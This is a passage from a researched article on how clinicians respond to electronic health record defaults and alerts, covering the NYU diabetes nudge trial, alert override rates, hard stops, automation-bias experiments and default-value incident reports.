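
Belli and colleagues call the reordered drug list a default, but nothing on it took effect unless the clinician picked a drug. For most of these patients, the real default was their existing prescription, which continued if the clinician signed the refill unchanged. The tools highlighted and reordered the alternatives but did not change that default.

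In a pilot at five clinics, the share of patients whose treatment met the guideline rose by 5.1 percentage points from the 16 weeks before the first tools went live to the last 16 weeks of the pilot. The researchers hadn't chosen the clinics at random, and about 29% of the patients had no later visit or blood test that could have shown a change.

NYU then randomised 66 clinics and gave half of them all six tools for 18 months. The trial's registry entry, NYU Langone Health's *A Randomized Trial of a BE-EHR Module*, records 7,630 patients. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (Viswanadham, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant difference between the groups at 6 months (p = .64), 12 months (p = .62) or 18 months (p = .88).

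The trial was large enough to detect an improvement of about five points, so the tools very probably did not repeat the pilot's gain, though the p-values alone don't rule out a smaller benefit. Guideline adherence may have been rising at the pilot clinics anyway, which a comparison with clinics that didn't have the tools would have shown.

### What the clinicians wrote

The alerts had an optional comment box, and Viswanadham and colleagues read what clinicians typed there before, during and after the trial. The alerts appeared 66,634 times. Clinicians left 764 comments but acted through the alert, such as by stopping a drug, only 67 times, about once per thousand alerts.

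Clinicians most often refused because they disagreed with the advice, a reason given in 308 comments. In 160 of these, the clinician wrote that the patient was doing well or had no symptoms of low blood sugar. In 78, the clinician objected to the guideline or the alert itself ("these prompts are silly", wrote one), and in 76 the clinician gave another medical reason, such as kidney disease. The next most common problem, raised in 203 comments, was that the alert had reached the wrong person or come at the wrong time. In 125 of those, another doctor was managing the patient's diabetes, and in 89 the clinician was waiting for a test result or the next appointment. In 69 comments, the reason was the patient, who typically didn't want to give up a drug that seemed to be working.

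Two of these reasons would be hard to address with a better screen. A clinician who thinks a patient is fine on the present dose already has a preference, and a highlighted recommendation only shows her that somebody else disagrees. A patient who refuses also has a preference. The misdirected alerts look more like a design fault, since the software could at least try to identify who manages the patient's diabetes.

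The figure of one action per thousand alerts understates how often clinicians followed the advice. In 208 comments, the clinician had followed it, for instance by reducing the dose to twice a day. But only five comments were on alerts that the software had logged as acted on, so clinicians must often have changed the prescription elsewhere in the record. The trial's null result doesn't depend on this count, because the trial measured whether the patient's HbA1c was in the recommended range.

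The comments may also be unrepresentative, since they came from 82 of the 373 clinicians who saw the alerts and cover about 1% of the alerts. The clinicians who wrote nothing may have had the same objections, or they may not have read the text. With each additional alert during the same visit, the odds that a clinician acted fell by about half, which suggests that attention was part of the problem. It is also unclear how many comments belong to the trial itself. Viswanadham and colleagues count 207 from a trial period that begins in March 2020, but according to the protocol, the tools went live at the trial clinics that December.

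NYU had also interviewed clinicians, but while designing the tools rather than to learn why the trial failed. The team interviewed eight key informants and held workshops and group interviews at two clinics. In testing, clinicians wanted comments to be optional and didn't want restrictions on ordering other drugs, and the designers agreed to both. Clinicians could also silence the chart advisory for a given patient for six months. These choices made the tools less annoying, but they also let clinicians ignore the advice with no extra effort.

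### Tests are easier to stop than drugs

Alerts had more success in a trial at Northwestern Medicine, in and around Chicago, though they worked least well for diabetes. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024) randomised 60 primary care practices with 371 clinicians in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*. Half of the practices got a short course and pop-up alerts about three kinds of unnecessary care, and the other half got only the course. The alerts described possible harms and, for one test, stated that most colleagues rarely ordered it.

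| Unnecessary care | Effect of the alerts, per 100 patients a year | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer blood tests in men aged 76 or over | −8.7 | −10.2 to −7.1 |
| Urine tests without a specific reason in women aged 65 or over | −5.5 | −7.0 to −3.6 |
| Overtreatment of diabetes in patients aged 75 or over | −1.4 | −2.9 to −0.03 |

The effect on prostate tests came almost entirely from the control practices, where testing rose by 8.2 per 100 patients while it stayed nearly flat at the others. Some of the effect on urine tests may come from better record-keeping, because a test counted as unnecessary if the chart didn't contain a suitable diagnosis.

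Clinicians who ordered either test against the advice had to type a reason or let the chart display "No justification given". The diabetes alert did not require this. Trinkley and colleagues rate publicly visible reasons like these 4 out of 5 for expected strength, one step below a default. Following the advice about a test also took less work, because the clinician only had to abandon an order, while following the advice about diabetes meant changing a treatment that the patient was used to.

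Caution about diabetes may also have been partly justified. Among patients who had been overtreated, poorly controlled diabetes, indicated by HbA1c above 9%, became slightly more common with the alerts (0.47 more per 100 patients, confidence interval 0.04 to 1.20).

Alerts can get doctors to stop some drugs. Mass General Brigham's *Leveraging EHR Notifications to Improve Deprescribing and Medication Safety for Older Adults* describes a randomised trial of alerts for primary care physicians whose patients were taking potentially inappropriate medicines, including sleeping pills and other drugs that make falls more likely. Hebrew SeniorLife's *Study Finds Simple EHR Alerts Help Doctors Safely Reduce Risky Medications* reports that the alerts helped and that serious adverse events did not increase. A doctor may more readily consider a sleeping pill unnecessary than a diabetes drug that is keeping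 a blood test in range.

### Making the clinician answer

Clinicians could ignore NYU's advisory, but an active-choice prompt requires an answer. It therefore gives a rough test of how often patients miss a treatment because nobody thought of it. Adusumalli and colleagues ran two randomised trials of such prompts for statins, both summarised in *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* (McErlean, McCollum and colleagues, 2025).

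The first trial, published in 2021, covered 82 cardiologists and 11,693 patients over six months. Some cardiologists got an alert that interrupted them and required a response, some got an alert within the patient's record that they could ignore, and the rest worked as usual. The trial measured the change in the share of patients on a statin at the recommended dose. Compared with usual care, this change was 2.4 percentage points higher with the compulsory alert (confidence interval −0.6 to 5.0) and 0.2 points higher with the optional one (−2.9 to 2.8). Neither difference was statistically significant.

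The second study, published in 2023, covered 158 primary care clinicians and 4,131 patients who had not previously been prescribed a statin. A prompt that required a choice, together with monthly feedback comparing clinicians with their peers, raised statin prescribing by 5.5 percentage points over usual care (3.4 to 7.8). When patients also got a text message four days before the appointment, prescribing rose by 7.2 points over usual care (5.1 to 9.1).

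Cardiologists may have firmer opinions about statins than primary care doctors do, but the two trials don't establish this, because their confidence intervals overlap. The second trial also added peer feedback and included only patients without a statin, so we can't tell from it what the prompt would have achieved alone. Cardiologists do respond to some prompts. In another trial that McErlean and colleagues summarise, 180 cardiologists at NYU treated patients with heart failure who were missing one of the recommended drugs. An alert let them prescribe the drug or enter a reason not to. New prescriptions went to 29.6% of patients in the alert group, compared with 11.7% under usual care.

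Prompts are less dependable than that result suggests. The same review covers five trials of alerts or messages about anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Appropriate treatment increased in only two of them.

Even the successful statin prompt had a much smaller effect than the 25 to 50 points that hospitals have achieved with ticked orders. If doctors had mostly forgotten about statins, a question they had to answer should have produced many more prescriptions. In most untreated cases, the doctor had probably decided against the drug or wanted to put off the discussion, or the patient didn't want it. A ticked order works mostly on clinicians who would neither request the item nor object to it, and a prompt can't influence them in the same way because it makes them form a view. The treatments also differ, since a patient may take a statin every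 day for decades, while a screening test adds one tube to a blood draw. A fair comparison would test a preselected order against an active choice for the same drug in similar patients.

### When a default has most effect

The best-supported condition for keeping a default is that the clinician has no strong preference. The default had less effect where doctors did have one, as with Synthroid at Penn. At NYU, clinicians had opinions about their patients' diabetes, and six tools together made no measurable difference.

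Clinicians are probably also more likely to keep a default when little is at stake for the patient, but the evidence for this is less direct. Defaults had large effects on orders for generic tablets and extra blood tests, which rarely change much for a particular patient. In the palliative care trial, clinicians rarely cancelled the default consultations even though the patients were seriously ill. The relevant stakes may be the harm that accepting the order could cause, and a consultation carries little risk even when the patient is close to death.

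A default should also work better when opting out takes more effort, for example when the clinician has to give a reason. Penn's hepatitis C order required a reason, but nobody knows how much that contributed to the default's effect. Even a little effort can be enough if the clinician is nearly indifferent, as Penn's generic checkbox showed.

A true default for NYU's patients would have been a refill request with a lower dose already filled in. It would probably have changed far more prescriptions than the alerts did, including some for patients who needed the old dose.

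## How often do clinicians override alerts, and are they right to?

In most studies, clinicians override between half and nearly all of the alerts they see. Reviewers who later check the charts agree with roughly half to four-fifths of these overrides, but the share depends heavily on the type of alert. They agree with nearly all overrides of duplicate-drug warnings, but almost none of the overrides of advice based on the patient's kidney function.

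### An old range and some newer figures

Papers on alerts still quote an override rate of 49% to 96%. The range comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, who searched for studies up to the end of 2004 and found nine that measured how often clinicians overrode drug safety alerts. The range leaves out some lower results. Doctors at one teaching hospital overrode only 27% of warnings about serious overdoses, and doctors in Montreal overrode 35% of alerts about harmful drug interactions. The reviewers suspect the Montreal figure is low because that study counted some interaction alerts separately, under toxicity.

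Several newer studies report override rates near or above the top of the range. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) counted a year of allergy alerts at a university hospital in Alabama for *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals, where the software produced more than three alerts per inpatient drug order. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers interaction alerts at one hospital.

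Clinicians less often overrode two alerts that had a narrower purpose. Samal and colleagues studied one, the pop-up about high blood pressure in kidney disease. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) analysed responses to the other, which appeared at Sanford Health, a health system based in South Dakota, when a doctor prescribed ibuprofen or a similar painkiller to a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of such drugs.

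| Study | Type of alert | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masud and colleagues | Drug allergy | 101,492 | 98.9% |
| *Retrospective descriptive assessment* | All medication alerts | 4,446,730 | 95% |
| *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* | Drug interaction | 7,098 | 92% |
| Samal and colleagues | High blood pressure in kidney disease | 1,243 | 59.6% |
| Massmann and colleagues | Painkillers and genes | 2,361 | 37.4% |

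These rates depend partly on what the researchers counted. The doctors in Samal's study deferred another 14.6% of the alerts until the next visit, so they overrode or deferred about three-quarters in total. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* also counts an alert as overridden if the doctor cancels the order but places it again for the same patient within 48 hours. Many doctors did this, and a study that recorded only their immediate response would count them as having complied.

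A hospital's overall override rate may also mostly reflect a handful of badly designed alerts. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 different pop-ups at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. The most frequent, a reminder to verify the medicines a patient took at home, appeared about 300,000 times in six months. Staff overrode it 99% of the time, often because a doctor had opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. Another, a prompt for nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, appeared for any patient whose long-term problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, whatever the reason for admission. Nurses overrode it 98% of the time.

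### The same rate with good and bad judgement

An override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians overrode the right alerts. Suppose that 1,000 alerts appear, 50 of them matter, and clinicians override 900. The 100 alerts they heed could include all 50 that matter or none of them. The table adds a third case, in which clinicians choose at random.

| How clinicians choose | Important alerts heeded | Important alerts overridden | Overrides that were right |
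|---|---|---|---|
| As well as possible | 50 | 0 | 900 of 900 (100%) |
| At random | 5 | 45 | 855 of 900 (95%) |
| As badly as possible | 0 | 50 | 850 of 900 (94%) |

The override rate is 90% in every row, so it doesn't show how well clinicians choose which alerts to override. The share of overrides that are appropriate is not much more informative, because when few alerts are important, that share can be 94% even if clinicians override every important one. The most useful figure is the share of important alerts that clinicians heed, but studies of overrides rarely report it.

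The example also shows why a target for the override rate can do harm. According to van der Sijs, one group of researchers proposed a maximum of 40%, without explaining the figure. To meet it here, clinicians would have to heed 600 alerts. At least 550 of those don't matter, and heeding each one could mean changing an order that was fine.

### What reviewers think of the overrides

Karen Nanji and colleagues found in 2014 that clinicians had overridden 82,889 of 157,483 outpatient alerts, or 53%. Reviewers judged 53% of the overrides appropriate, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. The same group's 2018 study of inpatients at a 793-bed teaching hospital found that clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and that about 60% of overrides were appropriate.

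Those averages combine alert types with very different results. Among inpatients, reviewers approved 98% of overrides for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts. The table shows three other types, all of which recommend a different drug or dose. A formulary alert suggests a product from the hospital's or insurer's preferred list.

| Basis of the recommendation | Overridden, outpatients | Overrides judged appropriate, inpatients |
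|---|---|---|
| Formulary | 85% | 82.5% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 2.2% |

Clinicians overrode the three types of alert about equally often, but reviewers agreed with most overrides of formulary alerts and almost no overrides of kidney alerts. The two columns come from different groups of patients, but reviewers in the outpatient study also approved only 12% of the kidney overrides. Clinicians in that study overrode 78% of kidney alerts, so they wrongly dismissed about two-thirds of them (88% of 78%). A clinician can see at once that a formulary alert is about cost or stock, but she may have to look up a blood test and work out a new dose to assess a kidney alert.

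The outpatient figures also imply that clinicians heeded at most about two-thirds of important alerts. Of every 1,000 alerts, they overrode about 526 and accepted the other 474. If the 53% of overrides judged appropriate holds for all of them, reviewers would have called about 247 overrides wrong. Even if every accepted alert mattered, clinicians heeded 474 of 721 important alerts. Some of the accepted alerts surely didn't matter, so the true share is lower.

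In other studies, reviewers judged most overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in primary care practices that had screened out many unimportant warnings. The researchers sampled overrides from the 62 providers with the highest override rates and still judged 68.2% of them appropriate. In an older study included in the 2006 review, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of the overrides of valid alerts.

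Reviewers at different hospitals can also reach opposite conclusions about the same type of alert. In the Saudi hospitals, reviewers most often found fault with overrides of drug allergy alerts, but Nanji's reviewers almost always approved such overrides. The Saudi team assessed only 307 alerts, but the contrast is a good reason for a hospital to check its own data before deciding that allergy warnings are safe to ignore.

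Most overrides don't lead to harm. In three studies covered by the 2006 review, 2.3% to 6% of overridden alerts were followed by an adverse event. Two of those studies also reported preventable events, which followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other. In intensive care, reviewers judged about four in five overrides appropriate, but the inappropriate ones were six times as likely as the appropriate ones to accompany actual or potential harm from a drug.

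### How many alerts deserve attention?

Erlangen University Hospital in Germany tested its alert software before introducing it and switched off 12 of the 19 kinds of check. The software still displayed 1,799 alerts for 160 patients. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, describe how pairs of pharmacists reviewed 647 of them, including every alert the software had rated severe. The pharmacists found the content correct in 535 and relevant to the patient in only 105, or 16% of those they reviewed. (The paper also gives a figure of 5.8%, but this divides the 105 by all 1,799 alerts, most of which nobody reviewed.)

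Some alerts were correct but irrelevant. Taking candesartan and spironolactone (both used for heart disease) together can raise potassium to a dangerous level, but the pharmacists judged the warning irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. That standard may be slightly too strict, since potassium that is normal today could be high next week. Other alerts were wrong. The software warned 28 times about the potassium in products that contain very little of it, such as a common laxative.

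On these figures, a doctor in Erlangen could have dismissed five out of six severe alerts and been right every time. Doctors there usually did take advice about drugs from pharmacists. They accepted 92% of the changes that pharmacists proposed on their weekly ward rounds, and the pharmacists had found nearly two-thirds of these problems without the software. But saying no to a colleague at the bedside is harder than closing a pop-up, so doctors may have accepted some proposals without judging them on their merits.

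The Alabama alerts were probably even less useful. Only 9.7% appeared because the prescribed drug was itself on the patient's allergy list; the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% she had received it since the allergy went into her record. Masud and colleagues estimate that the software could probably suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts safely.

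Even so, the details behind the 98.9% override rate don't suggest that clinicians were weighing each alert. They overrode 98.9% of alerts for drugs the patient had already taken and 98.8% for drugs with no earlier dose on record. They overrode 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was milder. A clinician might know from the patient that a drug is safe even if the chart contains no earlier dose, so a small difference between the first two rates would be understandable, but it's hard to see why there would be almost none.

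The reasons clinicians record for overriding alerts don't settle whether the overrides were right. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers that they often expect an allergy alert and pick a meaningless reason to get past it, such as the default in the override menu.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the usual explanation for this kind of blanket dismissal. Clinicians receive so many alerts that they run out of time and mental energy, and they ignore important alerts along with the rest. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, point out that researchers define the term poorly, and distinguish two possible mechanisms. In cognitive overload, a clinician with many patients, complex work and a stream of uninformative alerts has too little attention left to find the useful ones. In desensitisation, a clinician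 responds less to an alert the more often she has seen it.

Overrides caused by overload should be more common in busy visits and in visits with many alerts, while overrides caused by desensitisation should increase over months, even on quiet days.

In the NYU diabetes trial, clinicians became less likely to act with each additional alert in a visit, which is some evidence of overload. However, patients who set off several alerts tend to be sicker, and their treatment may be harder to change. A count of alerts also can't show whether the clinician was tired, rushed or unconvinced.

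The evidence that doctors become desensitised to alerts is mixed. At one Boston hospital in the 2006 review, the share of allergy alerts that doctors overrode rose from about half to about three-quarters over five years. Desensitisation could explain this, but the hospital's patients and allergy records may also have changed in that time. At Sanford, doctors accepted between 60% and 66% of the painkiller alerts in every year from 2020 to 2024, with no downward trend. But desensitisation may require an alert that appears every day, and this one appeared only about 2,400 times in more than four years across a whole health system, too rarely for most doctors to grow tired of it.

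Clinicians may also dismiss an alert quickly, without being fatigued, because they have learned that it is rarely relevant. One clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, felt no fatigue from the alerts at work because they were so ineffective that nobody relied on them. Participants also reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a chart, and one explained that he or she opens a chart with a specific goal in mind.

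These explanations call for different remedies. A lighter workload might help a clinician who is overloaded, but it won't do much for one who has good reason to distrust the alerts. Hospitals could address distrust by switching off the most overridden alerts, but van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, found this difficult to do safely across a whole hospital, because doctors differ in what they know about drugs and wards differ in how closely they monitor patients. For example, a cardiologist may never need a warning that could stop a new surgical trainee from making a serious mistake.

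### Making an alert harder to dismiss

Hospitals can also sort alerts into tiers, so that doctors have to do more to get past the important ones. An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai uses three tiers. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened in 2024 to the 123,914 prescriptions that the hospital's software flagged.

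| Tier | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Change the prescription or write a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Change the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The whole difference can't be attributed to the tiers, because the hospital did not assign them at random and presumably made alerts mandatory where the error was clearest. A single rule also strongly influenced the results. In April 2024, pharmacists corrected the maximum dose of a nasal spray for children aged 3 to 11, and flagged prescriptions for the spray rose from a few a month to about 3,000 in May. The spray accounted for 15,113 (37%) of the 40,877 prescriptions that the system stopped during the year, and most of these must have been in the warning tier. A doctor can correct a dose in seconds and has little reason to defend the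 old one.

Doctors were much less willing to accept alerts about a mismatch between drug and diagnosis. Only 1.7% of those prescriptions were stopped, compared with 67.8% of those flagged for dose or frequency. Pharmacists sometimes checked doctors' written reasons for overriding alerts, and approved 80% of the prescriptions they decided on. This mildly supports the doctors' judgement, but the pharmacists had only 30 seconds to respond before the system let the prescription through.

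The mandatory tier is a hard stop, and a randomised trial at two Penn hospitals found problems with one. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at Penn already phoned any clinician who ordered both. In August 2006, Brian Strom and his colleagues randomised nearly 2,000 clinicians to keep receiving the phone calls or to get an alert that blocked the second order.

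The researchers called the alert a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could bypass it by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Strom and Schinnar (2011) report in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* that clinicians used the pneumonia exception only seven times.

The trial counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 57.2% of 194 alerts in the blocked group and on 13.5% of the 148 occasions when the software recorded that a control-group clinician would have seen the alert. Strom and Schinnar describe the adjusted result as an 88% lower likelihood of reordering, but this is a reduction in the odds. Before adjustment, the share of reorders was about half as large in the blocked group as in the control group (42.8% versus 86.5%).

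Even that comparison may overstate the alert's advantage, because a pharmacist's phone call could easily come more than 10 minutes after the order. The 194 alerts concerned just 52 patients, so many came from repeated attempts to order a drug for the same person. The alert worked best in the first three months and became steadily less effective afterwards, though it still outperformed the phone calls when the trial ended.

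The researchers found that the alert had delayed or prevented treatment for four patients in the blocked group. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, never got it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. According to Penn Medicine, none was harmed, but the ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial after about six months. The board had at first hesitated to approve the trial because it thought the alert was so certain to work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

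Four patients in 52, or about one in 13, is a high rate of delayed treatment for a safety measure. The trial didn't measure how many bleeds the alert prevented, so we can't tell whether the benefit justified the delays. Strom considers this one of the very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter, yet some patients urgently needed both drugs. A hard stop for a less dangerous combination would prevent less harm and could delay treatment just as often.

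### Why clinicians keep defaults and dismiss alerts

The same clinicians who leave a preselected test in an order will close an alert without reading it. One explanation is that they do whatever lets them carry on. With a default, that means accepting the hospital's suggestion. An alert usually appears after they have decided what to order, so they have to reject its suggestion to carry on.

However, keeping most defaults and overriding most alerts isn't in itself evidence that clinicians act without thinking, because a careful clinician could do the same. Hospitals mostly choose defaults that suit the majority of patients, while only a small share of alerts are relevant. If a default is right for 90% of patients and, as in Erlangen, 16% of alerts are relevant, a clinician with perfect judgement would keep the default for 90% of patients and dismiss 84% of alerts.

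Penn's hepatitis C trial made a better comparison by proposing the same action for similar patients as either a preselected order or an alert. Clinicians ordered the hepatitis C test nearly twice as often when the admission form had it already ticked as when an alert suggested it. The test was equally suitable for both groups, so the clinicians' view of its value can't explain the gap. The ticked order was also in a more convenient place, but that still fits the explanation that clinicians ordered the test more often because it was easier to order.

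Other findings are consistent with this. The Alabama clinicians overrode nearly all alerts regardless of the danger, and the outpatient clinicians in Nanji's study overrode kidney alerts about as often as formulary ones. In a British survey covered by the 2006 review, 22% of general practitioners admitted to overriding interaction alerts without checking them. The Shanghai results by tier are also consistent, though the alerts in each tier differed.

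There is also good evidence that doctors can tell correct alerts from false ones. In one New York hospital, doctors overrode 68% of all alerts about doses for patients with kidney disease. They overrode a smaller share of the alerts that turned out to be correct, but still about half (48%). More than a third of the alerts were probably false alarms, so the doctors must have overridden nearly all of these to reach 68% overall.

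Some doctors also override an alert but follow its advice anyway. In the study by Samal and colleagues, doctors most often explained an override by saying they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient, all sensible steps before starting a drug. The study reports that 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alert got treatment in line with its advice, compared with 34.6% under usual care. Doctors mostly ordered that treatment outside the pop-up, so the alert's low acceptance rate greatly understates its effect on treatment.

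The painkiller alerts at Sanford show both influences at once. Unlike most alerts, they came with a default, which removed the painkiller from the order, so a doctor who clicked through accepted the advice. Doctors accepted 96.1% of the alerts for patients who had never had such a drug, but only 25.1% when the last prescription was less than 409 days old. The researchers chose the 409-day cut-off from the same data, which may exaggerate the contrast a little. The default was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the doctors or their patients. A doctor has a reason to continue ibuprofen if the patient has taken it for months without trouble, and stopping it would also mean an awkward conversation.

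High acceptance doesn't prove good judgement either. About 85% of the Sanford alerts concerned patients who break the drug down somewhat slowly, and the guideline generally recommends a lower dose for them. But the alert's default was to remove the drug, and only 2.6% of the doctors' responses changed the dose. When the patient was new to these painkillers, 81% of responses removed the drug without replacing it. Massmann and colleagues suggest that the alert may have led prescribers to reconsider whether the patient needed a painkiller, but some prescribers may just have accepted the preselected option.

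## How do wrong defaults get through, and who is meant to catch them?

Wrong defaults get through when the clinician who signs an order doesn't notice the mistake and everyone afterward checks their work only against that order. The signer is formally responsible, but hospitals also count on alerts, pharmacists, nurses and barcode scanners to catch what the signer misses. At a San Francisco hospital in 2013, none of these stopped a teenager from taking about 39 times the intended dose of an antibiotic.

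### Automation bias in an experiment

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output, or to assume nothing is wrong when the software gives no warning, despite other available evidence. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the clinician acts on wrong output, for instance by not prescribing a safe drug because of a false warning. In an omission error, the clinician misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. Signing a wrong preset dose is closest to a commission error, and assuming a dose is fine because no alert appeared is an omission error, so a single bad order can involve both.

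Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested for both errors with 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients in a simulated system. Every patient's list contained one drug that was clearly unsafe for that patient, and a pharmacist rated most of these errors as serious and one as potentially lethal. For three patients, the software gave a correct alert about the unsafe drug. For another three, it missed the unsafe drug and warned about a safe one. For the last three, it gave no alerts, and the students knew this. A standard drug reference was always available on screen.

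| Alerts | Missed the unsafe drug (omission) | Left out a safe drug (commission) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped enormously, but with wrong alerts the students did much worse than with none. (The paper describes the rise in omission errors as "28.7% more", but this is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the rise was 58%.)

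The table also gives a rough idea of how reliable such software has to be. If it is right for more than about 41% of patients, students should miss fewer unsafe drugs with it than without it. But it has to be right for about 96% of patients before they stop leaving out more safe drugs than they would without it. The second threshold is uncertain because it depends on the small gap between 7.4% and 5.3%, which could be due to chance. Both thresholds also assume that people trust the software equally however accurate it is, but Lyell and colleagues cite research that found people check automation less when it is more reliable, and are worse at noticing when it fails.

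The design may have exaggerated the omission errors. Each patient had exactly one unsafe drug, so a student who acted on a false alert may have thought she had found it and stopped looking. Whenever the system failed to flag the unsafe drug, it also gave a false alert, so the experiment can't show the effect of a missing alert alone. The researchers had also described the alerts as highly accurate, though the alerts were wrong for half of the patients who had them. But the researchers had told every student to check the alerts against the drug reference.

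Students followed nearly two-thirds of the false alerts, whereas clinicians in hospitals override most alerts of any kind. The simplest explanation is that the students hadn't yet learned to distrust alerts. They saw at most one planned alert per patient, and few had any training in electronic prescribing. Defaults are more like the alerts in the experiment than those on a ward, because most defaults are right, so clinicians have good reason to trust them.

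It is unclear how to reduce the bias. According to Lyell and colleagues, researchers have tried teaching people about it, prompting them to verify the output and letting them experience failures, all with little success. Some people look at the information that contradicts the software and still don't take it in.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

Experienced clinicians seem less susceptible to wrong suggestions, but not immune. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment, published in 2023 by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell further, from about 80% to about 20%.

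However, the experienced readers scored 82.3% with a correct answer already on the screen, which presumably helped them. Compared with no suggestion, a wrong one therefore probably lowered their score by less than the full 37 points. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as grounds for a hypothesis, not as proof.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, made the missing comparison. Nine readers looked for brain aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) in 20 scans, once with AI markings, some of them false, and once without. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of the falsely marked scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it was 63.3% both times.

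The two studies had different results for the most experienced readers, and each tested only a handful. Spotting a false mark may also be easier than resisting a wrong overall rating, because the reader can look at the marked artery and see that it is normal. Similarly, a doctor can check a preset dose if she knows the usual dose by heart, but if she rarely prescribes the drug, she has nothing to compare the number with, however senior she is.

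### What incident reports show

Hospital staff report some of the errors that defaults cause. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency, analysed these reports. Its analysts began with 1,249 reports from June 2004 to February 2013, found the word "default" in 487, and kept 324 that were about default values in EHR software (I Advance Senior Care, *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*).

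Of the 324 reports, 200 concerned errors in timing. Suppose a once-daily antibiotic has a default time of 9 a.m., and a doctor orders it at 10 a.m. Unless she changes the time, the patient waits 23 hours for the first dose. Another 71 concerned a wrong dose, and 28 concerned orders that the software had stopped automatically, which can happen when a drug has a preset end date and nobody extends it.

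Only 168 reports gave enough detail to identify where the wrong value came from. In 128 of these, someone had failed to change a default. In 19, the software had overwritten a value the user had entered, and in 16 the user had left part of the order blank and the software had filled it in. The last two groups are worrying because a clinician who has typed the right value has little reason to check it again.

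*Default values impact patient safety*, an account of the analysis by the record vendor MEDITECH, attributes 40% of the 324 errors (about 128) to users, for example because they forgot to change a default. But defaults exist so that clinicians can leave them alone, and the same reports could equally count as cases where the hospital had preset a value that didn't suit the patient.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inappropriate use of EHR default values harms patients*, 97% of the events did no harm. Four harmed a patient, and two of those patients needed hospital care.

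These figures can't be used to calculate how often defaults go wrong, because the reports don't provide a full count of the errors or of the orders in which one could have happened. An error is counted only if someone notices it, connects it to the software, and describes it in words that a search for "default" will find. A patient who goes home with 30 tablets when she needed 10 is unlikely to appear in any report, because the prescription looks normal to everyone involved. The 324 reports work out at about 37 a year for a whole state, which must be a small fraction of the true number. The 97% also doesn't mean that a wrong default has a 3% chance of hurting someone, because staff may be more likely to notice and report some errors than others.

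The agency's analysts knew about the problem. In an earlier analysis, *The Role of the Electronic Health Record in Patient Safety Events*, Sparnon and Marella wrote that a lack of safety data was a major obstacle to judging how safe these systems are. Reports are more useful for showing how errors happen, and a single well-documented case can show this as well as several hundred short ones.

### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

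In *The Digital Doctor*, Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes the case of a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease. The boy was in UCSF's children's hospital for a colonoscopy and was also due his usual dose of Septra, a common antibiotic that combines trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole.

The intended dose contained 160 mg of trimethoprim, the amount in one double-strength tablet according to Pfizer's product label, *SEPTRA*. But doctors calculate many doses for small patients in milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg). The children's hospital did this for patients under 40 kg, and the first version of the boy's order used mg/kg.

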